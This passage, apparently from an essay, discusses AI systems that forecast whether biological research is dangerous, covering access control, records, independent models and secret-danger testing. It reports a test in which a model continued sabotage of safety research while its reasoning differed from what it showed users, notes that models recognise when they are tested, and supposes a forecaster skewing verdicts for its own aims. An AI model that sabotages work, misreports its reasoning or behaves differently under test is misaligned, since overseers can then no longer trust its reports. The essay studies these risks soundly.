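Restricting access has a weakness, because the people with the best reasons to use such a system are also the most able to misuse it. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development. A degree and a laboratory affiliation are therefore not enough to qualify somebody for access. The system's records would also need protection, since a list of research flagged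 as too dangerous to pursue would be extremely valuable to a thief.

The operator could delete the system's reasoning after each verdict so that nobody can steal it, but someone who stole the system itself could generate the same reasoning again. Deletion also removes the evidence that a scientist would need to appeal a wrong verdict, or that investigators would need after an accident. It makes sense to delete the reasoning for a proposal that everyone has abandoned, but to keep a sealed copy while a decision can still be challenged.

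### Can people trust the forecaster?

All this assumes that the system reports its actual conclusions. A system with its own aims might approve research that served them or exaggerate the danger of research that threatened them, and it could easily hide this if it gave only a one-word verdict.

Some evidence suggests that models can misrepresent their work. The AI Security Institute found no model that sabotaged safety research without prompting. It also gave models records of work in which sabotage had already begun. In 65% of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match what it presented to users. The figure for two older models was 5% to 8%. The institute also found that models often recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

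Bengio's answer is to build forecasters that have no stake in what happens after they answer. If that works, it removes the motive to mislead, but nobody has yet shown that it works in a system as capable as today's leading models. In the meantime, an operator can ask several independent systems. If each of three systems misses 20% of dangers and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same one less than 1% of the time:

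0.2³ = 0.008

If half of each system's misses come from a shared blind spot, the figure is about 10%. The evidence suggests AI systems often share blind spots. In tests by Tu and colleagues, the systems' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measured results. Three models trained on the same papers are therefore closer to one opinion than to three. A human specialist from a different field may add more than a fourth model, even if the specialist is less accurate on average.

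Esvelt proposes testing models on dangers that only a few people know about. Biologists who have kept a worry private could question new models in a secure setting. On a larger scale, one set of AI systems could hold a huge number of conversations with the new model, while others, each trained to recognise one secret danger, searched the transcripts. If one found its danger, the biologist who trained it would be told, and the developer could add safeguards before release. Esvelt wants to stop models from revealing dangers to the wrong people, but the same test would also show whether a forecaster can recognise a danger it has never read about.

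There are few such secrets, and each test risks exposing one. A perfect record on a handful would also prove little. A system that recognises only 55% of dangers would still pass five out of five about 5% of the time:

0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05

The test would also need harmless proposals that look alarming, since a system that always answers "dangerous" would otherwise get a perfect score. Developers could find plenty of both kinds in history. For example, they could train a model only on text from before 1974 and ask it which industrial chemicals might damage the atmosphere. If it flagged CFCs but not most of the others, that would be better evidence than anything available now, and the test would put no secrets at risk.
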